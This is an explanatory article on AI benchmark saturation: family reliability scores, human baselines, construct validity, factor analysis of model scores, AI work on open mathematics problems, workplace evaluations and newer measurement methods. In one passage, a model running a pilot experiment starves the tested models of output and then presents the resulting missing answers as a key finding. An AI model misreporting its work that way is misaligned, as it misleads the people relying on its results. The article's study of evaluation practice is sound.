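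The researchers gave each question to 18 models six times, without tools. Their main measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. To estimate it, they calculate the share of possible sets of four tries, out of the six for each question, that contain only right answers. A question with six right answers scores 1, and a question with five scores 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets exclude the wrong answer. The family's score is the product of its four question scores, so a single wrong answer in 24 tries lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

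The last column of the table shows what family pass^4 would be if all 16 tries were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass^4, one question (%) | Family pass^4 (%) | Family pass^4 if tries were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 70 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 34 |
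| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 | Below 1 |

The top five models average 85.8% on family pass^4, compared with about 60% if their tries were independent, so their errors must be concentrated in a small number of questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. Its pass@4 is 97.9%, almost the same as its pass@1 and pass^4. It therefore nearly always solves all but about 2% of the questions (roughly 11 of 544), which it fails so consistently that asking again would seldom help. Weaker models are less predictable, and across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model sometimes gets right.

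Errors are much less concentrated within families. If GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the four questions in a family were unrelated, its 97.5% on single questions would give a family score of 0.975⁴ ≈ 90%, close to the actual 92.4%. When a leading model fails any try at one question, it usually solves the other three in the family on all six tries. It seems to have the skill but to fail because of something in one version of the question.

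Different models often fail the same version of a question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together they got it wrong on 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions. Errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern, but they probably explain few of the failures. Although the human panel had solved only the seed questions, the researchers also audited the variants, which were about as hard for the models as the seeds. An AI judge rated only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct.

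The researchers also report a "Family Reliability Gap", which ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. This figure exaggerates inconsistency because it compares family pass^4 with a very lenient measure, the probability of at least one right answer in 16 tries at four different questions. A model that always solved three of the questions and always failed the fourth would have a gap of 100 points on that family, even though its results never changed. Pass^4 on single questions is a better guide to whether a model's answers change between tries.

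Some failures are refusals rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, and its family pass^4 would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals counted as correct. A user who needs an answer might reasonably count refusals as failures, but they don't show whether the model could solve the question.

### Selected questions and human slips

The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a panel of older models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the test is much harder for models than ordinary simple questions. Suppose the panel fails 1,000 of 100,000 easy questions, and a new model fails 3% of those 1,000 and none of the others. It would score 97% on the selected questions but 99.97% on the full set. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing questions, so the questions weren't chosen for most of these models'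 own mistakes, but new models often share weaknesses with older ones. The scores are useful for comparing models and finding weak spots, but they don't show how often a model fails at everyday tasks.

The other objection is that people make mistakes too. Four people tried each seed question, and they got 90.8% right on the seed questions in the final test. Each of the top five models scored about five to seven percentage points higher on a single try, although the models' scores also include the variants.

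The researchers did not ask people to answer any question more than once or to try the variants, so there is no human score for family pass^4. If people's mistakes were independent, 90.8% accuracy on one try would give about a 21% chance of getting 16 out of 16. The real figure would be higher because people find some questions harder than others, but nobody has measured it. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 seed questions (63%), but that figure combines different people's answers, so it doesn't measure how consistent any one of them is.

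The test therefore shows that people and the leading models fail at different simple tasks, not that people are more reliable. On the seed questions before the final selection, people were most accurate on questions about images (84%) and least accurate on arithmetic and following rules (76%). For example, three of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. The models showed the reverse order on the final seed questions, averaging 98% on arithmetic and rules and 83% on images, though the percentages aren't directly comparable because the two sets of questions differ.

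### Errors in reading images

An AI judge classified 73% of the models' wrong answers as errors of visual perception. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one. The judge was Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models being tested, but a second judge from Google assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

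Longer reasoning helps much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. A model can recheck a calculation in writing, but more writing may not help if it has misread the picture.

Only about 8% of the wrong answers come from the kind of weakness that GSM-Symbolic exposed by adding irrelevant details, where a model responds to a familiar pattern and misses what the question says. In these cases, the model overlooked a changed detail and answered the well-known version of a riddle, or it accepted a false premise. These errors make up less than 1% of all answers, but many of the questions have no familiar version that a model could confuse them with.

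In March 2026, people were also much better than models at reading clocks, scoring about 90% on ClockBench against 50.6% for the best model. The model score is probably out of date, because models have improved quickly at visual questions since then. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 30.5% of the visual families in *Humanity's First Exam*, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 62.4%. Neither model was on the panel used to select the questions, so the selection can't explain the rise. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.2%.

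## What a high score shows about general ability and real work

A high score is good evidence that a model can do tasks that closely resemble the test, but it is weaker evidence for tasks that resemble it less. A model can outscore people on a professional exam and still produce work that an employer would reject. In November 2026, two models roughly tied on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores finished 17 percentage points apart on tasks from Epoch's own office, and neither met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. But scores on one test do predict scores on others, and in 2026 AI systems solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

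### From a score to an ability

"This model scores higher than people on a reading test, so it reads better than people" sounds like a single step, but it relies on four premises:

1. The model's score is genuine, with a sound answer key and no help from having seen the questions.
2. The human score comes from suitable people under comparable conditions.
3. The questions are a fair sample of the tasks that make up reading.
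4. A test-taker that does well on these questions also does well on reading tasks outside the test.

Researchers can check human and model scores by examining the test and how people and models took it. Construct validity is harder to establish, because it requires evidence that the questions represent reading and that success on them carries over to other reading.

Exams for people can rely on what we already know about people. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and doesn't check whether the learner can tell a child from a traffic cone, because any person who can drive through a town can do that. A computer might complete the same route without that ability, so a pass supports a broader conclusion about a person than about a computer.

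Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that no benchmark can measure general ability. Their paper's title, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, refers to a children's book in which *Sesame Street*'s Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a limited number of rooms, and the door marked "everything else" leads outside. In their view, benchmarks such as GLUE are limited in the same way. The questions come from particular people and sources, and nobody can draw a representative sample of the tasks that general ability covers without a full list of them, which doesn't exist.

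A finite test can measure a broad ability if its questions are a representative sample. A poll of 1,000 voters can represent a country because the pollster knows who the voters are, and a few hundred questions can represent six-digit multiplication because anyone can generate such questions at random. It is much harder to get a representative sample for an ability with no clear boundary, such as language understanding. A benchmark score can't establish general ability in such cases, but that doesn't mean models lack it.

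Claims about narrower abilities can fail too, because benchmark builders often choose questions that are easy to get. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that about 27% relied on such convenience samples. It gives the AIME as an example. Students take that exam without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a high score may not carry over to problems with awkward numbers. The review also found that only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

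### Why scores on different tests rise together

There is a good argument that high scores across many benchmarks reflect general ability. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. If each test measured only its own narrow content, a model's score on detecting sarcasm would be a poor predictor of its score on working out dates. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and many attribute it to a general mental ability that every test draws on.

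Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured how closely the scores of 4,395 open-weight models correlate across 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both tasks. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that involve looking up the properties of listed objects, but only 0.11 between a task about sport and one about working out who is telling the truth.

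Factor analysis is a way of looking for a few unseen quantities, called factors, that could produce such correlations. In the simplest version, one factor affects every test:

score on a test = loading × factor + error specific to that test

A test's loading is the strength of its connection to the factor. With all scores on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If every test had a loading of 0.8, every correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which happens to be Kearns's average. Real correlations vary, so researchers usually fit several factors and calculate how much of the tests' shared variation each one explains.

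In Kearns's basic analysis, one factor accounts for 72% of the shared variation and has the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Ilić and Gignac, whose 2024 study Kearns re-examines, found a similar factor in a sample of 591 models and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that the factor is a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so if an analysis leaves out size, the effect of size will look like a general ability.

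Model size only partly explains why models that score well on one task tend to score well on others. The number of parameters accounts for about 47% of the differences between models on the dominant factor, and other causes, such as better training data, account for the rest. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task's scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained.

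Kearns also built a statistical model of the scores that includes the AI models' size. The dominant factor then splits into three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, to common sense and sarcasm, and to keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that including size shows the general factor to be an illusion. But the analysis also changes the scale of the scores, which stretches differences near the top and bottom, and this change accounts for almost all of the split. With the same change of scale and no information about size, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%.

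Kearns also used the common pattern to predict scores, leaving out each task in turn, estimating the models' abilities from the other 18, and using those estimates to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing task. Two ways of estimating ability each gave smaller errors than model size alone on all 19 tasks. A model's scores on familiar tests therefore help predict how it will do on a new one, at least when the new one is another set of multiple-choice puzzles from the same collection.

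Whether high scores in some subjects predict ability in others depends on why the scores rise together. Schools with more money tend to have better orchestras and better football teams, even though practicing music doesn't improve anyone's football. Similarly, a developer with more computing power and better data can improve a model's law and chemistry separately, raising its scores in both. The correlation would then hold for subjects that developers work on but could fail for those they neglect. Scores alone aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from a single ability that helps with every task.

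A claim about one specific ability also needs evidence that tests can distinguish it from other abilities. Scores on two mathematics tests, for example, should agree with each other more than either agrees with scores on a history test. Otherwise, a high mathematics score may show only that the model is good at benchmarks. Epoch AI's index gives some sign that separate abilities exist. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

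### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics avoid most of the doubts about benchmarks. A model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist, there is no answer key that could contain errors, and the human baseline is everyone who has tried the problem without solving it.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October 2026, posted results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro session, so the results didn't depend on huge numbers of attempts at one problem.

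Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by trying many cases until one breaks the rule. The rest needed a general argument. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment from the mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognised a favourite technique in two of the solutions. The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and thought the two problems could hardly be further apart. The model had learned from published human work, as mathematicians do, and applied what it learned where an expert on the technique did not expect it.

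Some problems remain open only because few people have tried them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) accounts for this by ranking open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

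This is much stronger evidence than a perfect score on the AIME, because it shows that AI systems can do original mathematics beyond the level that any exam for people was designed to test. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given, but a mathematician who solved 6% of a list of 4,000 open problems would be the most productive in history.

A high score on a mathematics benchmark is evidence about mathematics, which differs from most jobs in how results are judged. A reader or a program can check whether a proof is valid without knowing what an employer wanted, but in most jobs, deciding what counts as a good result is part of the work.

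### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded the results against lists of what they would expect from an employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch would be content to automate the task. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

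Models tend to meet the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that about two-thirds of the job is done. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra had just set the record on Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks, but in one pilot experiment it limited the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A mistake like that makes a report unusable, however many other requirements the report meets.

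The next round, in November, included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, despite their near tie on the index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

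Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores and performance on real work can differ because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models specifically for them. But a gap of 17 points on so few tasks should be treated with some caution. If the November round was about the size of the October one, two tasks on which Fable 5.2 met every requirement and GPT-6.2 Astra met none would be enough to produce it.

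Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore applies only to the remaining tasks, not to all of Epoch's work.

A different model ranks first on another set of work tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, although they consider it weak at software engineering. A company choosing between the two models would learn more from testing them on a few dozen of its own tasks than from either ranking.

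Freelance projects are harder still for models. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare a model's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, such as an architectural design or an animation. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began. A second professional would also score below 100%, because some of their work would be worse than the first one's, but that can't account for a score as low as 15.8%. Several stronger models have come out since Fable 5, so the best score may now be higher.

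### Twelve accountants and four tasks

Mercor's *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) shows a model far ahead of professional accountants on tasks from their own field. The 12 participants were licensed junior accountants with about five and a half years of experience on average. They did four simplified tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. Each task was to search a company's files for the figures needed to close its monthly accounts, do the calculations and fill in a table.

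The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in less than ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The model cost $0.21 per requirement met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants at the typical American wage for the job.

Mercor sells evaluation data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that older tests are too easy and that AI developers need new ones. The low human score is a more basic problem. The accountants tested have worked in the profession for years, but they would soon have lost their jobs if they got only 37% of a company's figures right every month. The tasks must therefore differ from normal accounting in some important way.

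Barton explains several of the differences. The task writers originally designed the tasks to make models fail, so they included requirements that are realistic but easy to miss. The requirements also build on one another, so overlooking a single number could make most of the table wrong. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and did not already know the company. The task writers had predicted average scores of 30% for junior accountants and 55% for more experienced ones.

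The model's lead still counts, because the model faced the same traps and avoided all of them. The study is good evidence that Claude Opus 5 is better than junior accountants at finding every relevant detail in an unfamiliar set of files. This skill is valuable, and Barton notes that it is also among the things models do best. The study didn't measure talking to clients or knowing which questions to ask.

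Even for this skill, the 20 perfect attempts are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only four tasks. A model that always passes 80% of such tasks and always fails the rest would have a 41% chance of passing all four.

### Decisions for European executives

Experts did better than AI models on business decisions in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 413 questions, written by 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management from their own cases. Each question has a checklist of 5 to 10 points that its author thinks a good answer must cover. For example, a good answer about a personnel decision in Germany has to include the works council, a body that represents employees.

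Two experts graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. They rated its general quality from 1 to 5, marked it against the checklist and ranked it against the other answers. An answer counted as solving the question if its average quality rating was at least 3 and it covered at least 60% of the checklist.

| Source of the answers | Questions solved (%) | Ranked first (%) | Quality (1 to 5) | Checklist covered (%) |
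|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4 | 74.2 | 4.33 | 94.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 4.14 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3 | 22.5 | 3.91 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 7.9 | 3.64 | 47.5 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4 | 5.7 | 3.04 | 37.8 |

The experts' advantage comes almost entirely from covering more of the points on the checklist. Fable 5 covers a third fewer of them, but is only 0.19 points behind on general quality. The experts answered just 33 of the 413 questions, and they had written those questions and checklists themselves. Having decided which points an answer needed, they would naturally include them, while an equally good expert who had never seen the checklist might have left some out.

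Sovrano AI, the company behind the benchmark, also selected the questions in a way that lowered the models' scores. Question writers had to revise each question or its checklist until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, covered no more than 60% of the points on average. This took about 30 attempts per question. Since 60% is also the pass mark, the process removed nearly every question that the small model could have solved, and larger models probably miss some of the same points. Repeated revision could also have filled the checklists with points that few people besides the question's writer would think of.

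The rankings are better evidence for the experts, because they reflect which answer the graders preferred overall. The expert's answer came first 74% of the time, compared with the roughly 14% expected if all seven answers to a question had been equally good. However, the graders could see the checklist, and they often disagreed. The correlation between their rankings implies that two graders put a given pair of answers in the same order only about two-thirds of the time.

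Arnal and colleagues found that people who knew a case well gave better advice on it than mid-2026 models working without tools or web access. They conclude that leading models are far below the professional standard, but they would need answers from experts who didn't write the questions to find out whether models are worse than executives in general.

### Analysing language

The first claims that AI had surpassed people at reading, made in 2018, were based on a test that only required highlighting a phrase. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) requires explanations instead. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 open-ended questions with ideal answers, and six of these experts scored the responses of 17 models.

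In one question, a speaker with a lot of background to explain gets the reply "Drop the lore man," which could mean "tell me the whole story" or "leave it out." An answer must give both readings to get full marks. Another question quotes Othello calling Desdemona "Excellent wretch!" and asks how the speech shows his jealousy. The right response is to reject the question, because Othello has no suspicions at that point in the play and "wretch" was a term of affection.

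The models did best at explaining logical relations between statements, but even the strongest had trouble with ambiguity, literary style, what words refer to, and questions that contain a false assumption. The models tested included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out more than five years after a system first passed the human score on SuperGLUE.

Foster and colleagues argue from this unevenness that training adds language skills piece by piece, without producing a general ability to interpret language. One of their reasons is that two base models (not yet trained as assistants) could do almost none of the tasks. But base models continue text rather than respond to requests, and the team gave them no worked examples, so the format may explain some of their failure.

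People can also have general ability despite uneven skills. Few would conclude that a phonologist who is poor at literary criticism lacks a general understanding of language. The benchmark compares models' answers with ideal answers that specialists wrote in their own fields, so a model would have to match a linguist, a logician and a Shakespeare scholar to get full marks. It reveals weaknesses that older tests missed, but it can't show whether models do better or worse than educated readers without scores from those readers.

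### Which conclusions a high score supports

If the scores are sound, a model that beats a well-chosen group of people is better than that group at the same kind of task under the same conditions. If the result also holds up when the questions are changed and the test is repeated, it is reasonable to drop "under the same conditions". On this basis, Claude Opus 5 is better than junior accountants at extracting figures from unfamiliar files, which is a substantial claim, though narrower than "better at accounting".

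High scores on many different tests are also a reason to expect a good score on the next one. This expectation should be strongest for tests in the same subject and format. It should be weaker for work that is hard to grade, because developers have less to train on there. A small trial with real tasks can show that the expectation is wrong.

An exam score alone can't show that a model can do a job. The model has to be tested on samples of the work, chosen without regard to whether models fail them, and people who would have to use its results should judge them. Professionals who didn't write the tasks should do them too. Each of the work studies above lacks at least one of these features, which helps explain why models look far better than professionals in one study and far worse in another.

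A model's success or failure at one task is an unreliable guide to its ability at a very different one. A model that proves a famous conjecture may still be unable to plan experiments, and a badly planned pilot experiment doesn't show that its mathematical ability is fake.

Whether all this amounts to general intelligence depends partly on the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines it fairly modestly as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition, with important gaps that are harder to describe now that simple errors have disappeared. This is an informed judgment from someone who has used the model widely, but turning it into a measurement would require an agreed list of those tasks and a fair way to sample from it, and nobody has either.

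## Ways to measure models after saturation

People usually respond to a saturated benchmark by writing a harder one, but models now catch up with new tests almost as fast as people can write them. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% in January 2025 to 74.2% (with tools) in November 2026. Other methods get more out of existing tests by linking their scores on one scale, by comparing how models reached the right answers, or by measuring cost and reliability as well as accuracy. One more method measures how long a task a model can finish, and another measures how well it predicts text. All of these can distinguish between models that an old test can't, but most give little direct evidence about any particular ability. This is a serious weakness when a company has to decide whether a model is safe to release.

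### Harder tests

MMLU-Pro, introduced in 2024, has more than 12,000 questions with ten options each, so guessing gives about 10% instead of MMLU's 25%. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy typically drops by 16% to 33% from MMLU to MMLU-Pro. The lower scores leave room for differences between models to show again. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about 1% apart on MMLU and 9% apart on MMLU-Pro. Rewording the prompt changed scores by about 2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 4% to 5% on MMLU.

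The new test stayed useful for less than two years. By early 2026 the top 15 models all scored between 87.0% and 91.2%, and their order no longer made much sense. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was third with 89.3%, ahead of its successors GPT-5 (87.1%) and GPT-5.2 (87.4%). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because on 12,000 questions the standard error of the difference between two such scores is only about 0.4 points. But a different prompt could account for a gap of two points, so such small differences may have little to do with ability.

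Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started much lower. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in January 2025, and Stanford HAI counts a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year. By August 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported 74.2% for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, but that model could use tools, so comparing the two scores doesn't show how much of the rise came from the model itself. A model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%, because some answers in the key are wrong.

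The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, so from the start only about a third of the scale was left to measure improvement. The new version is also less precise than the 2,500-question original. If two models score around 68% and only their totals are known, one must lead by about four points on HLE-Diamond to rule out chance, compared with less than three on a test of the original size.

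The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be hard for models but not for people. For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation tested more than 400 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The human score is therefore 100% for the panel, but about 60% for the average participant. Models scored below 10% at launch. In February 2026, Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is above the average participant's score and below the panel's. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover.

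Some newer tests have no maximum score. In Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase, models work on realistic business projects, and AI judges compare pairs of their reports for the quality of the analysis and presentation. The test combines the results with marks for meeting specific requirements to give each model a rating like a chess player's. The rating has no maximum because a better report can always win more comparisons. The disadvantage is that the rating depends on the judges' taste. Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different developers to reduce the risk that a judge favours models from its own family.

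Models can score close together even on a scale with no maximum. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best models from four companies were within 22 rating points of one another in March 2026. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a model with a 22-point lead would win about 53% of comparisons.

### New questions on a schedule

Another option is to keep the format and regularly replace the questions, as LiveBench and MathArena do. This protects against contamination, but it reduces saturation only if the new questions are also harder. For example, LiveBench's top five models were almost tied despite its regular updates.

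Replacing questions also makes it harder to follow progress. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test's spring edition and its successor scores 84% on the autumn edition. The successor may be better, or the autumn questions may be easier. To find out, testers have to run the old model on the autumn questions. If the old model scores 85%, the apparent improvement was a small decline. Testers can't do this check once a company has withdrawn the old model.

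Benchmarks also need continual updates, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* argues that writing and checking tasks takes so much time and money that it is hard to keep pace with the leading models.

Artificial Analysis replaces whole tests instead of single questions. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks. In September 2026 the firm dropped GPQA Diamond from the index, calling the test "exceptional" but saturated, and gave more weight to tests with hidden questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The version that followed contains nine tests, including HLE-Diamond but none of SQuAD, SuperGLUE, MMLU, MATH or GPQA. Because the versions average different tests, a score of 60 on one doesn't mean the same as 60 on the next.

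### Linking many tests on one scale

A combined scale compares old and new benchmarks using models tested on both. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI. It uses the formula from Ho and colleagues, which relates a model's score on a benchmark to the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

In the invented example below, models B and C took an old test, X, and a harder new one, Y. To keep the arithmetic simple, both curves have a slope of 1, and the difficulty of X is set to 0.

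| Model | Score on X (%) | Score on Y (%) | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 73 | 12 | 1 |
| C | 88 | 27 | 2 |
| D | Not tested | 73 | 4 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. **Place the models that took X.** A score of 50% means that capability equals difficulty, so A is at 0. Scores of 73% and 88% correspond to one and two units above the difficulty, so B is at 1 and C is at 2.
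2. **Use B and C to place Y.** A score of 12% is two units below a test's difficulty, and 27% is one unit below. Both models therefore put the difficulty of Y at 3.
3. **Place D.** Its 73% on Y is one unit above the difficulty, so D is at 4.

D is four units ahead of A, although they never took the same test. The scale also predicts that D would score about 98% on X, where it would be hard to distinguish from other strong models. With real data, results from the shared models are less consistent, so software has to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

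This method takes little new work because it uses existing scores, and it can show trends that outlast any single test, such as the faster progress since April 2024. Ho and colleagues suggest that the scale could also give early warning of a sudden acceleration. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, though the method also raised many false alarms when the rate hadn't changed.

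However, mistakes spread through the links. Suppose that B and C had seen some of X's questions in training, and that this raised their estimated capabilities by one unit each. Their true capabilities would be 0 and 1, so the true difficulty of Y would be 2 and D's true capability would be 3. Contamination on X would therefore have inflated D's estimated capability, even though D never took X.

The scale also needs some tests that the best models still fail. If a model got every question right on every test, its estimated capability would have no upper limit. Epoch AI's figures for Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of late 2025, may already show a milder version of this problem. Its score is 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, which extends further above the score than below it. If the ranges for newer models are about as wide, GPT-6 Astra's overall lead of 166 to 164 over Claude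 Fable 5.1 is weak evidence that it is the better model.

A single number also hides differences between subjects, unless Epoch AI calculates a separate scale for each one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the index has most of the weaknesses of the tests it combines.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon expresses ability in units that anyone can understand. METR's researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then test models on the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time:

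probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon / task length)))

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6. Its expected success rate is about 23% on tasks that take people four hours, and 80% on tasks that take them about 12 minutes. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a user can safely leave the model to do an hour's work.

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model would fail half the time, has no maximum, unlike a percentage. But measuring it requires tasks long enough for models to fail, and METR had nearly run out of them by early 2026. That February, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% range from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the estimate was very noisy because its set of tasks was nearly saturated. When a model completes almost every task, its horizon lies beyond the data, and small changes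 in the assumed curve can change the estimate a lot.

METR can add longer tasks, but they are expensive to calibrate. Timing five experts on a task that takes a working week requires about 200 hours of paid work, and some of the experts may fail to finish. The result also depends on which experts METR times. Someone who already knows the software may need a fraction of the time a newcomer does, so the same model would have a shorter horizon if METR timed only such people.

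The 2025 LessWrong post *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that METR's time horizon mixes the ability to keep working for a long time with knowledge of programming and machine learning. Short tasks in METR's set tend to be easy, such as a web search, while long ones tend to need specialised knowledge and harder problem-solving. A model that learned more about machine learning could therefore gain a longer horizon without getting better at long tasks in, say, bookkeeping. A cleaner test would vary the length of a task while keeping its difficulty and subject the same.

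Both METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index show progress speeding up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress was 40% faster from October on the time horizon and 90% faster from April on the index. Because the two measures agree, the acceleration is less likely to come from the index's choice of benchmarks. But Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, and both measures include a lot of the programming that developers trained those models to do.

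### What right answers reveal

Two models can both get full marks on a saturated benchmark even if one works quickly and surely and the other tries several wrong approaches first. The benchmark still produces a transcript, a full record of how each model solved each question. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 study by LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and others, an AI judge compared these transcripts to predict how models would do on harder questions.

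The researchers first calibrated the judge's comparisons on older models whose ability on hard questions they already knew. The table compares the resulting errors for newer models with the errors from assuming that each newer model was as capable as the average older model.

| Subject | Average squared error, assuming the average | Average squared error, comparing transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2.14 | 0.14 |
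| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The error fell by a factor of about 15 in programming, which accounts for much of the overall 5.3-fold reduction, and by a factor of about 3 in mathematics and science. Only the improvements in programming and cybersecurity were statistically significant. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of solutions or having a judge score one transcript at a time, were much less accurate overall.

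Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge made the method's error three to four times as large in programming, cybersecurity and science. This is a practical problem because the companies with the strongest models often keep the reasoning private. Even with the reasoning hidden, comparing transcripts was still more accurate than the simple assumption, at least in programming, for all six closed models in the study, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

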